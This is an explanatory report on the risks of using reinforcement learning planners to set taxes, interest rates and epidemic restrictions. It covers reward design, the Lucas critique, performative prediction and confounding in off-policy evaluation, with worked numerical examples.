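# Risks of using reinforcement learning to design economic and public health interventions

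## How a reinforcement learning planner would set public policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a total score over time. Engineers have used it to play Go, dispatch taxis and cool buildings. More recently, researchers in economics, epidemiology and computer science have tried it on government decisions, such as how heavily to tax each income bracket, when to close schools, whom to inspect or help, and where to set the interest rate. In their studies, almost all of which take place inside computer models, an RL program called the *planner* acts as the government, central bank or health authority. It takes an action, observes the result and adjusts what it does next.

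### A weekly choice of restrictions

During an epidemic, a health authority might choose once a week among four restriction levels, from no measures to full lockdown. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for nearly the same problem, set in England's COVID-19 epidemic, with decisions every ten days rather than every week.

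The *state* is the situation at the time of a decision, including how many people are susceptible, infected, vaccinated or in intensive care. An authority can observe only a small part of it. The epidemic model of Iannucci and colleagues sorts the population into fourteen groups, but the planner observes only the number of intensive-care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, which countries can usually report even when their other data are poor. The *action* is the restriction level. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another study of simulated epidemic control, adds uncertainty to both the state and the action because, in practice, infection counts are inexact and people do not follow lockdown orders exactly.

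After each action the planner receives a *reward*, the number that training pushes it to maximise. Here the reward is a cost with a minus sign in front. For each day,

$$r_t = -\kappa_{\text{icu}}\,y_t - \kappa_{\text{soc}}\,C(a_t,\ell_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the number of occupied beds, $a_t$ is the restriction level, $\ell_t$ counts the consecutive days at that level or a stricter one, and the two $\kappa$ terms are weights. The function $C$ is the social and economic cost of restrictions. It is zero with no measures, creeps up with the logarithm of $\ell_t$ under mild closures, and rises by 200 points a day under a semi-lockdown and 800 a day under a full one. The tenth day of full lockdown therefore costs 8,000 points before weighting, against 2,000 for the tenth day of semi-lockdown. If occupancy passes 6,000 beds, a flat penalty of 100,000 replaces the whole formula.

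Iannucci and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration and invite policymakers to substitute their own. The choice matters because the planner has no other measure of a good outcome. With $\kappa_{\text{soc}}$ set to one, the 125th consecutive day of full lockdown carries the same penalty as a day on which intensive care has collapsed.

The planner's objective is the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less:

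$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the ways the epidemic might go, and $s_t$ for the state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between zero and one. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per week, a harm ten weeks away counts about 90% as much as the same harm today; if $\gamma$ is 0.9, it counts about 35% as much. Restrictions do harm at once and save hospital beds weeks later, so a low $\gamma$ biases the planner against closures. The *decision rule* $\pi$ maps what the planner observes to what it does. RL researchers call this a "policy", but below, "policy" means only public policy.

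Q-learning is one of the two methods that Iannucci and colleagues use to find a good $\pi$. It uses a table with a row for each band of bed occupancy and a column for each restriction level. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from choosing that level in that band. The planner starts with arbitrary estimates and runs through a simulated epidemic, usually choosing the level with the highest estimate in the current row and occasionally a random one. After each step, it moves the estimate in the cell it just used slightly towards the reward it received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate in the row for the new occupancy. Over many simulated epidemics the estimates settle, and the decision rule is then to choose the level with the highest estimate in the current row. The usual proof that the estimates settle does not cover this case, because 2,000 occupied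 beds can belong to a growing epidemic or a shrinking one, so Iannucci and colleagues rely on experiments instead. Larger planners replace the table with a neural network.

### Why not forecast, or calculate the answer?

A forecaster estimates how many hospital beds will fill and leaves the decision to officials. This is enough when the decision doesn't affect what is being forecast. But a lockdown changes infections, and infections change what the authority should do the following week. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) distinguishes problems with this feedback from those without it, where a prediction followed by a fixed rule can match or beat reinforcement learning with far fewer resources.

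Optimal control, an older branch of mathematics, deals with feedback. Given equations for how an epidemic responds to restrictions, it finds the course of action with the lowest total cost. Iannucci and colleagues describe earlier epidemic studies of this type as one-shot planning, in which the analyst computes a schedule from a model without randomness. An RL planner instead produces a rule for reacting to whatever happens. *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology* finds that RL is often better suited to problems with discrete actions and adaptive feedback.

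Dynamic programming, the classical technique for sequential decisions, also yields a rule for reacting, and engineers often recompute their schedules as new data arrive, so this contrast is easily overstated. A more important difference is that dynamic programming requires the probability of every next state after every action and repeatedly sweeps through all the states. RL needs only samples, so a simulator that the planner can run is enough. But Rawat reports that RL lacks the convergence guarantees of exact dynamic programming and can settle on a poor rule with no warning sign, and that the exact calculation generally does as well or better where it is feasible.

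Comparing every possible plan is often infeasible in public policy. Choosing among four restriction levels each week for a year allows about 2 × 10³¹ schedules, even before accounting for variation in the epidemic. The effects of each measure also take time to appear. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) reviews thirteen epidemic planners, several of which keep a memory of the preceding days or weeks to account for incubation and testing delays. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes similar difficulties in designing taxes: theorists must simplify an economy heavily to solve it by hand, historical records lack the outcomes of taxes that nobody levied, and real-world experiments are rare and ethically awkward.

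### Where the planner learns

A planner learns partly by making mistakes, which do the least harm in a *simulator*, a computer model of an economy or epidemic that researchers build from theory. There it can try a ruinous decision a million times without making anyone ill. But it can only learn the causes and effects that the modeller built in. Iannucci and colleagues, for example, give each restriction level its own transmission rate and require the rate to fall as the level rises. Their planner can therefore learn how much a stricter level helps, but not whether it would backfire, for instance because people move their gatherings into private homes. When a rule learned in a simulator performs worse in the world, researchers call the difference a *simulation-to-reality gap*.

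Another option is to fit the model to *logged data*, meaning records of past situations, the decisions officials took and what followed. Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues, in *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, trained a planner on COVID-19 data from 186 countries, and it did better than the average government within their simplified model. Most of the central-bank planners that Rawat surveys are trained in models fitted to economic data. This approach also requires demanding assumptions, and Rawat sets out the main ones. The records must include every common cause of the decision and the outcome. Otherwise there is *confounding*, and the planner may attribute to a measure an effect that something else caused. The records must also cover the actions that the new rule would take. An authority that never locked down while its hospital wards were empty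 has no data on what an early lockdown does. Finally, people must respond to the new rule as they did to the old one. Collecting more of the same records fixes none of these problems. They also affect *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data produced under an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would perform.

A planner that learns by live experiment needs fewer assumptions than one that learns from records of officials' decisions. It acts on real people and chooses partly at random, so hidden circumstances cannot be correlated with its choices as they can with an official's. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, see this as one attraction for public agencies, which could measure a programme's effect while running it. The method still assumes that one person's treatment does not alter another's outcome, which is doubtful in an epidemic, where closing one district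 protects the next. Results must also arrive in time to be useful. Henderson and colleagues give the example of Brazil's anti-corruption audits of local governments, which can take years, so the agency has to pick next year's targets before it knows what this year's audits found. The people on whom the planner tries its worse ideas also suffer the consequences. Rawat notes that even businesses seldom let a system learn from scratch in live use.

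For live public programmes, researchers often use a simpler relative of RL called a *bandit* algorithm. Like RL, it balances trying new options against repeating good ones, but it doesn't account for how an action now changes the situation later. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a city that maintains its buildings and bridges on a fixed budget. A bandit would choose which structures to inspect this year, while a full RL planner would work out a maintenance schedule over many years.

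In practice researchers mix these approaches. The planner for England takes its structure from epidemic theory and re-estimates the transmission rates from bed counts before each decision. Because the planner's choices differed from the government's, no real data existed on their consequences, so Iannucci and colleagues generated the missing bed counts from their own epidemic model, fitted to the whole record. In a 300-day simulation, both versions of the planner put substantially less load on intensive care than the government's actual measures had. This comparison is only as reliable as the epidemic model that produced the planner's results.

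### Four fields, and who uses planners in them now

In taxation, a planner sets the rate for each income bracket in a simulated economy. Its reward is a *social welfare function*, a formula that combines everyone's circumstances into one number. One that Zheng and colleagues use is equality multiplied by productivity. The workers in their economy are *co-adapting agents*, simulated people who keep learning while the planner learns.

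Most epidemic planners resemble the running case. Eleven of the thirteen planners that Bolshov and Chumachenko reviewed weigh the severity of the outbreak against social or economic harm.

Welfare allocation is a narrower task. The planner distributes something scarce, such as tests, inspections or a caseworker's time, without changing the general rules. One possible use that Henderson and colleagues discuss is identifying disability claims that are likely to succeed, so that officials can review them quickly.

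When the planner sets interest rates, the state typically consists of inflation, unemployment, the gap between actual and potential output, and the current rate. The action is a change in the rate, and the reward falls as inflation and unemployment move away from their targets.

No government appears to let an RL planner set policy in any of these fields. Rawat's March 2026 survey found confirmed deployments in recommendation, advertising, taxi dispatch, stock control and video compression, among other areas. Macroeconomic policy, in Rawat's words, "is nowhere", because governments cannot experiment cheaply or safely on live decisions, often cannot randomise them, and wait a long time for results. All thirteen epidemic planners in the June 2026 review ran in simulation. Bolshov and Chumachenko call for trials during real outbreaks and want the systems to be "transparent decision-support tools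 rather than autonomous enforcers". Zheng and colleagues say the conclusions from their main simulated economy are not meant for use in the real world.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the central banks' umbrella organisation, holds that AI should not replace humans in setting interest rates, according to Reuters' *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says* (2024). NDTV quotes a participant in a survey of central banks who took a similar view: "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people." The BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* lists four uses for AI: compiling statistics, supporting monetary policy with analysis, overseeing payment systems and supervising the financial sector. A separate 2026 survey, reported in Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*, found that most central banks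 still analyse the economy with traditional models and that most of their economics departments now add machine learning.

A ministry could still be consulting an RL planner without disclosing it. Published surveys would miss that, but they would be much less likely to miss a government that had let a planner make the decision itself.

Narrow uses exist and predate the current interest in AI. New York State's tax department adopted a system, developed with IBM, that suggests how to pursue each person who owes back taxes. Best Practice AI's *New York State increased its collections from delinquent revenue by 8%* reports that collections rose by $83 million from 2009 to 2010, though changes in the economy may explain part of the increase. The system had no part in setting tax rates. Henderson and colleagues also cite an RL system for testing travellers at a border, which found infected people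 more efficiently.

### What could go wrong

A planner that moves from these narrow uses to setting policy faces three problems. First, it can misjudge cause and effect from historical data, because officials acted for reasons that the records leave out. Second, people change their behaviour when the rules change, so a relationship that held under the old rules may fail under the planner's. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument. Third, the planner maximises a *proxy indicator*, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome people care about, so its score can rise while people's lives get worse.

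The next sections explain why we might expect these failures, then review evidence from simulated economies and outbreaks, models fitted to historical data, experiments in which people live under a planner's rules, and trials in working health and welfare programmes. The report then discusses what a regulator should ask for, because that depends on how much each kind of evidence can show.

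## Theory: why people's responses can undo a learned rule

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised the usual way of comparing economic policies. Government economists fitted large statistical models to past data, entered a proposed tax or interest rate, and read off the predicted effect. Lucas accepted that these models forecast the next few quarters well, but he denied that they could predict the effects of a different policy. A reinforcement learning planner trained in a simulator fitted to historical data repeats the same calculation thousands of times, so his objection applies to it with little change.

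### Lucas's argument

The models had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ describes the economy at time $t$, $x_t$ is what the government does, and $\varepsilon_t$ stands for random shocks. The economists estimate $\theta$, a list of numbers such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, they change $x$ and leave $\theta$ alone. But $\theta$ summarises the decisions of households and firms, who decide partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do later. Lucas therefore wrote policy as a rule with its own parameters $\lambda$, and made $\theta$ depend on them:

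$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is a random disturbance to policy. A new rule changes what the government does, and it also changes how people react. A model with a fixed $\theta$ misses the change in people's reactions. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

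For a planner, $G$ is the decision rule and $F$ is the simulator. Training searches for the $\lambda$ that earns the highest reward, while $\theta$ stays fixed at its estimate from historical data. The further the search moves from the rule that officials followed, the less reason there is to trust $\theta$. Testing the simulator on held-back data from the same period won't expose the problem, because officials were following the old rule then too. A good forecasting record doesn't rule it out either. Forecasters in the 1970s kept their models accurate by refitting them often and adjusting the constants after a run of errors, and Lucas took this as a sign that $\theta$ was drifting, partly because people were adapting.

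The resulting errors can be large and go in either direction. One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which lets firms subtract part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bill. The standard estimate of its effect assumed that firms saw every change in the credit as permanent. But governments meant it as a temporary stimulus, which gave firms a reason to buy equipment before it expired. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, he calculated that the credit's arrival would raise investment by about 4.5 times as much as the standard estimate implied, or about seven times as much if the credit came and went every other year. He expected a more realistic model of delays to reduce the 4.5 somewhat. In this example, firms' responses amplify the policy's effect,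 although some of the extra investment is equipment they would otherwise have bought later.

### A worked example

Responses can also cancel a policy out. The Phillips curve is the historical tendency for output and employment to be high when inflation is high. Suppose that output, measured as a percentage above or below its normal level, follows

$$y = 0.5\,(p - p^{e})$$

where $p$ is inflation and $p^{e}$ is the inflation that people expected. Only surprises matter. A firm that sees the price of its own product rise cannot tell at once whether customers want more of the product or all prices are going up, so unexpected inflation leads it to produce more.

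In the historical record, inflation varied randomly around an average of 2%, and people expected 2%. Substituting 2 for $p^{e}$ gives $y = 0.5p - 1$. A regression of output on inflation finds this line, which describes the period correctly. The line has no separate term for expectations because they were constant throughout the period.

A planner trained on the fitted line calculates that inflation of 6% will raise output to 2% above normal. It does at first, but once people expect 6% inflation, output is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0% above normal, and inflation is still 6%. If the planner then returns inflation to 2% while people still expect 6%, output falls to 2% below normal.

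In Lucas's version of this model, even the slope of 0.5 depends on policy. It reflects how much of a surprise price rise firms attribute to their own market rather than to general inflation. If the two sources vary equally, firms attribute half of the rise to their own market. If a new rule tripled the variance of general inflation, they would attribute only a quarter, and the slope would fall to 0.25. A planner that made inflation more erratic would therefore get less output from each surprise price rise.

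### Epidemics and tax years

The same structure appears wherever people and the authorities respond to the same information. Suppose each infected person would infect two others if nobody took precautions. People cut their contacts by 5% when the news reports 100 cases a day, and by 30% when it reports 1,000. In the past, the health authority closed venues only at 1,000 cases a day, which cut transmission by a further 30%. Each infected person then infected 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98 others, so the outbreak slowly shrank.

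A simulator with a single transmission rate for closures would use 0.98. A planner trained in it might reasonably close venues at 100 cases to stop the outbreak sooner and reopen earlier. But at 100 cases people are hardly being careful, so each infected person infects 2 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 1.33 others and the outbreak keeps growing.

A modeller can fix this simulator by making people's caution rise with reported infections. It is harder to model how caution depends on the rule itself, which is what Lucas meant by $\theta(\lambda)$. People who have learned that the authority acts early may stop taking their own precautions, or may crowd into bars the weekend before a closure they expect. Re-estimating the transmission rate before every decision, as the planner for England's epidemic does, detects such a change only after it has happened.

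In taxation, people can move income between years. Suppose a consultant earns $100,000 a year in the top bracket, where the rate is 30%, and a planner announces that the rate will rise to 40% in January. If the consultant didn't respond, their tax over the two years would rise from $60,000 to $70,000. But the consultant can bring $40,000 of next year's invoices forward to December, and then pays 30% of $140,000 and 40% of $60,000, a total of $66,000. A planner who looked only at the second year's records would conclude that the higher rate had cost the government $6,000. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming, as distinct from evasion, and the simulated workers in their economy learned to do it.

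### Retraining on the new data

An obvious remedy is to retrain the planner on data collected after people have adapted. Computer scientists have studied this cycle as *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that influences its own target. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely.

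Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one forecast must still come true after publication if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. They did not show that this outcome would be desirable.

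Perdomo and colleagues separate these two questions. Let $\phi$ be the rule in use, $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ the data that appear once people have responded to it, and $\ell(z;\phi)$ the loss from using $\phi$ on a data point $z$. The *performative risk* is the average loss after people respond:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi)}\,\ell(z;\phi)$$

The best rule minimises this quantity. A *stable point* $\phi_S$ satisfies a weaker condition:

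$$\phi_S \in \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi_S)}\,\ell(z;\phi)$$

Here every candidate rule is evaluated on the data that $\phi_S$ produced. Someone who retrains on those data gets $\phi_S$ back, so they have no reason to change it.

The inflation example shows how a stable point can be bad. The planner's reward is output minus one twenty-fourth of the square of inflation, and the calculation leaves out random surprises.

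| Inflation (%) | Inflation people expect (%) | Output (% from normal) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 6 | 2 | +2 | +0.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | −2.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original data, 6% inflation has the highest predicted reward. Once people have adapted to it, a new regression finds $y = 0.5p - 3$. The planner retrains on this line and chooses 6% again, because the slope is the same and a return to 2% looks worse. Every further retraining gives the same result. Yet zero inflation would earn more than any other rate once people expected it. The planner cannot learn this from data collected at 6%, because everyone in those data expects 6%.

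Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable point when $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here, $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data shift when the rule changes, $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss. They also showed that the stable point is close to the best rule when people respond weakly. When people respond more strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is high whenever the forecast is low and low whenever the forecast is high, so each new forecast reverses the last. A similar cycle could occur if a health authority relaxes restrictions whenever it forecasts few infections.

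Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) found in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that retraining that settles on one rule can do worse than retraining that cycles between rules. In a simple case of their construction, the data point that follows a rule $\phi$ is $z = 0.75\phi$ and the loss is $-\phi z + \phi^2/2$. Each round of retraining replaces $\phi$ with 0.75 of its previous value, so the rule shrinks towards zero. But once people have responded to the rule, the loss is $-0.25\phi^2$, which is highest at zero, so retraining converges to the worst rule available. The case is artificial and doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that convergence can't be treated as evidence that a rule is good. Accurate predictions aren't sufficient evidence either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples of predictions that match average outcomes exactly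 but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Miller and colleagues recommend anticipating people's response to a rule instead of adjusting the rule after they respond. The analyst first estimates how the data change with the rule, then looks for the rule that performs best when that change is taken into account. For a planner, this means training in a simulator where the simulated people respond to the rule.

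### Simulated people who adapt

Zheng and colleagues write that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". Their simulated workers are co-adapting agents that adjust to each new tax schedule, so the planner never treats old behaviour as fixed.

In the inflation example, simulated people who are rewarded for forecasting inflation correctly could replace the fixed expectation of 2%. The planner would try 6% and gain for a while, then lose as people came to expect it. If its training gave enough weight to later rounds, the planner would abandon 6% and move towards zero. A planner trained on the regression line could not learn to do this.

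What the planner discovers, though, is how the simulated people respond. Their responses match those of real people only if the modeller has given them the right preferences. The workers of Zheng and colleagues maximise

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where $C$ is money, $L$ is labour, and $\eta$, here a fixed number, sets how quickly extra money loses its value to the worker. Take a worker who lives on wages alone, and raise the tax rate from 20% to 40%. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the worker's best response is to work 25% less. If $\eta$ is 1, where the money term becomes a logarithm, hours don't change. If $\eta$ is 2, the worker puts in about 15% more to protect their income. Simulated workers would adapt perfectly well in all three cases, and the planner would learn three different tax schedules. Nothing in the training reveals which one suits the actual population.

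The modeller also has to list everything that people might do. The workers in this economy cannot hide income from the planner, but the consultant with the December invoices could leave some of them off the tax return, set up a company or move abroad. A simulator without these options makes high tax rates look more productive than they are, and longer training does not correct the error.

Zheng and colleagues also model only rational behaviour, arguing that taxes involve high stakes and recur every year, though they say their framework could include less rational people. Assuming rationality is reasonable for a large company's tax department, but less so for a family facing an unfamiliar benefit rule for the first time. The simulated workers, by contrast, live through the same ten tax years repeatedly. Even with that practice, the workers may not learn to act rationally, since RL can settle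 on poor behaviour without any warning sign.

Lucas argued that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when they and the public share an understanding of it. He did not think that people work out a government's intentions instantly, and he argued that nobody can forecast their responses to a series of unexplained decisions. He wrote that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will react "must take the latter into their confidence". A neural network that sets tax rates, and changes whenever its operators retrain it, would be hard to explain to the people whose responses it depends on.

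Finally, one rule may be consistent with several patterns of behaviour. Suppose a central bank always raises interest rates by less than inflation rises. If people come to expect higher inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, spending rises, and inflation goes up as they expected. If they expect low inflation, inflation is low. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) models American monetary policy in the 1970s in this way. A training run ends up in one pattern, which may differ from the real population's. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that mapping all the possible equilibria of such games remains a substantial challenge.

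The claim to escape the Lucas critique therefore holds inside the simulator, but it holds for real people only if the simulator models their preferences, options and ways of learning correctly and these stay the same under the new rule. Rawat observes that structural econometricians put most of their effort into estimating preferences and constraints from data, while engineers in the RL tradition usually take the objective and the dynamics as given. A simulator with co-adapting agents still requires estimates of those preferences and constraints.

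### How much the critique has mattered

Macroeconomists tried a similar solution decades earlier. They built structural models, which derive behaviour from people's tastes and the available technology instead of from past correlations. They expected the parameters describing tastes and technology to stay the same when policy changed. Central banks widely use the modern versions, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models.

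The record of DSGE models is a reason for caution about relying on simulated people to settle the matter. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* estimated a DSGE model on American data while letting its parameters drift, and found strong evidence that they did. The parameters for how firms and households set prices moved with inflation, so a model that describes pricing correctly at 2% inflation may be wrong at 6%. In *DSGE models and the Lucas critique*, Hurtado asked whether such models would have given policymakers better advice in the 1970s than the Phillips curves they used. Central Banking's *Spanish paper preaches caution over DSGE models* quotes his warning that the models "can lead to mistaken policy evaluation at critical times".

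Other economists have asked whether the critique matters much in practice. The Federal Reserve seems to have changed its behaviour substantially around 1980, yet simple models without expectations often looked stable across the change. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tested whether this was surprising. He simulated economies in which people look ahead, so the critique is true by construction. Halfway through, he changed the central bank's rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve's had changed, then fitted a simple backward-looking model to the data. A standard test for a break, set to give false alarms 5% of the time, typically found a break in about 6% of samples and never in more than 16%. The estimated coefficients also barely moved. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the test found more breaks,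 but still in fewer than half of the samples.

Lubik and Surico replied that the test was flawed because it assumes that the size of random fluctuations stays constant, when a change of policy alters their size too. In their own simulations, the standard test detected the change in the output and inflation equations at most 10% of the time, and a corrected test detected it about five times as often. In American data from 1960 to 2005, the corrected test found breaks in output, inflation and interest rates, which they dated to between 1980 and 1983. However, the simulated change of policy was drastic, from a rule that permits many patterns of inflation to a rule that permits only one. The correction made less difference when they simulated a milder change.

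Both studies allow for small policy changes that people hardly react to. Leeper and Zha (2003) developed a framework for projecting the effects of hypothetical interest-rate paths while respecting the critique, and economists use their term "modest" for a change that does not noticeably alter behaviour. Rudebusch adds that a model that held up under past changes would not necessarily suit rules outside historical experience. This caveat matters a lot for RL planners, because part of their appeal is that they might find rules nobody has tried. People might barely notice a rise in inflation from 2% to 2.5% for a while, but the planner in the worked example aimed for 6%.

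In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) prove that, in a broad family of models, economists can work out what would happen under a different policy rule, including the effects of people's changed expectations, without knowing people's preferences. It is enough to measure how the economy responds to a surprise change in policy today, and to news today of a change at each later date. The proof requires the economy to respond in proportion, so that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect. That may be a tolerable approximation when a central bank moves its rate by a quarter of a point, but it is a poor one in an epidemic, because hospitals can cope with each additional patient only until they run out of beds.

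## Theory and retrospective tests: what historical data can hide

McKay and Wolf's method needs measurements of how an economy responded to surprise changes in policy. These are scarce because officials seldom act at random. They order lockdowns when they fear a wave of infections and raise interest rates when they expect inflation. This confounding can make a planner get cause and effect backwards, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to a new rule.

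### A surge that nobody recorded

Suppose an outbreak is about to surge in half of all weeks. Officials sense when this is the case from talking with doctors, but nobody writes it down. They lock down in 80% of surge weeks and 20% of calm weeks, and a lockdown always cuts deaths by 40%.

| Type of week | Officials' decision | Share of all weeks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | Lockdown | 40% | 60 |
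| Surge | No lockdown | 10% | 100 |
| Calm | Lockdown | 10% | 12 |
| Calm | No lockdown | 40% | 20 |

The planner's data contain only the decision and the number of deaths. Weeks with a lockdown average (0.4 × 60 + 0.1 × 12) / 0.5 = 50.4 deaths, and weeks without one average (0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 20) / 0.5 = 36. If officials had decided by tossing a coin, the averages would have been 36 with a lockdown and 60 without. Lockdowns therefore appear to increase deaths by 40% when they actually reduce them by 40%, and a planner rewarded for preventing deaths learns never to lock down. Following that rule would raise average weekly deaths from 43.2 to 60.

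More weeks of data would only make the estimates of these two averages more precise. The planner also cannot find the mistake by analyzing the log more closely, because a country where lockdowns really did cause deaths could produce the same log.

### Scoring a new rule on old records

Off-policy evaluation, which scores a new rule on data from an old one, usually works by giving some past records more weight than others. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

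$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of records, $R_n$ is the total reward in record $n$, $\pi_e$ is the probability that the new rule would take the recorded action, and $\pi_b$ is the probability that officials took it. A record gets a large weight if the new rule would have made the same decisions but officials rarely made them.

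We can test the rule "always lock down" on single weeks of the example. Officials lock down half the time, so each lockdown week gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and every other week gets zero. The estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 50.4 = 50.4 deaths, the same wrong answer as before. If someone had recorded the surges, lockdown weeks would get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 during surges and 1/0.2 = 5 in calm periods. The estimate would be 0.4 × 1.25 × 60 + 0.1 × 5 × 12 = 36 deaths, which is correct.

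So the formula works only if there is no hidden confounding, an assumption that statisticians call *sequential ignorability*. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) write in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that this assumption is "almost always violated" when the rule behind the old decisions is unknown, as it is when people made those decisions.

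Namkoong and colleagues also show that a modest hidden influence compounds over a series of decisions. A hypothetical weekly grant to districts, which has no effect, illustrates this. Half the districts will prosper anyway. Officials can tell which ones, and give them the grant in two-thirds of weeks, while the other districts get it in one-third. Among districts that received the grant in a given week, 67% go on to prosper, compared with 97% of those that received it five weeks running. An evaluation of the rule "always give the grant" would therefore predict that 97% of districts will prosper, when the true figure is 50%.

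Even without confounding, the number of past records that match a plan falls very quickly as the plan gets longer. If past decisions were coin flips between two actions, the chance that a record follows a given 20-step plan is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so an evaluation with a million records would rest on roughly one of them. Health services may have a million patients, but there are only about 200 countries. If 186 countries had each flipped a coin every week to decide whether to lock down, on average fewer than one would still match a given plan after eight weeks.

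Developers can avoid this shortage by fitting a model to the records and simulating the new rule in it. But the simulation can greatly overestimate how well the rule works. When Gottesman and colleagues simulated a rule for dosing intensive care patients, it scored about 70. They calculated that a rule under which every patient survived would have scored about 50, unless it also shortened their stays.

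### Decisions that nobody took

If the records contain no examples of an action in a given situation, the planner's estimate of that action's value there is a guess. A Q-learning table keeps its arbitrary starting value, and a neural network extrapolates from other situations. Some of these estimates will be too high, and because the planner picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated.

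Gottesman and colleagues saw this happen with the sickest patients. Doctors had treated almost all of them aggressively, and many had died. There was little or no data on similar patients who went untreated, so the program's results suggested that doing very little might work better.

*Offline RL*, which learns from a fixed set of records, therefore usually includes some form of caution. One version subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of past examples $n$ grows, and chooses the action with the highest value of

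$$\hat Q(s,a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

where $\hat Q$ is the estimated total reward and $c$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose an authority closed schools early on four occasions, with an average of 10 deaths, and waited on 400 occasions, with an average of 20. If $c$ is 40, the penalty is 20 for closing early and 2 for waiting. The scores are −30 and −22, so the planner waits.

This protects against choosing rare actions that happened to turn out well, but not against confounding. In the lockdown example, officials chose each option in half of all weeks, so the penalties are equal and tiny, and a cautious planner would be just as wrong and just as confident as an incautious one. Caution also keeps the new rule close to the old one, which limits how much it can improve. Gottesman and colleagues accept this limit and advise developers to look for the best of the decisions that doctors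 already make, because the data can't reveal a brilliant treatment that nobody has tried.

### Ways to correct for missing information

The simplest correction is to record the confounder. If surges are recorded, an analyst can compare 60 deaths with 100 in surge weeks and 12 with 20 in calm weeks, and get the right answer. This works if the analyst has recorded every confounder, which no statistical test can confirm. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the decisions what information they considered.

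The planner must also retain the information in the records, but designers often compress it. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 types by their current measurements and trained a dosing rule on the types. When they repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the new rules recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time, and only 14% with 200 types. At most one of these rules could be the best, and the procedure did not identify which.

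Another approach uses an *instrument*, which Rawat defines as something that changes the treatment without directly changing the outcome. Suppose the committee that orders lockdowns meets every other week, on dates fixed a year ahead. In weeks when it meets, officials lock down in 90% of surges and 30% of calm weeks. In other weeks they need an emergency procedure, and they lock down in 70% of surges and 10% of calm weeks. Meetings raise the share of weeks with a lockdown from 40% to 60%. Average deaths are 40.8 in weeks with a meeting and 45.6 in weeks without one. Twenty extra lockdowns per hundred weeks prevent an average of 4.8 deaths a week, so each lockdown prevents 4.8 / 0.2 = 24 deaths. The analyst has found the true effect without knowing which weeks were surges.

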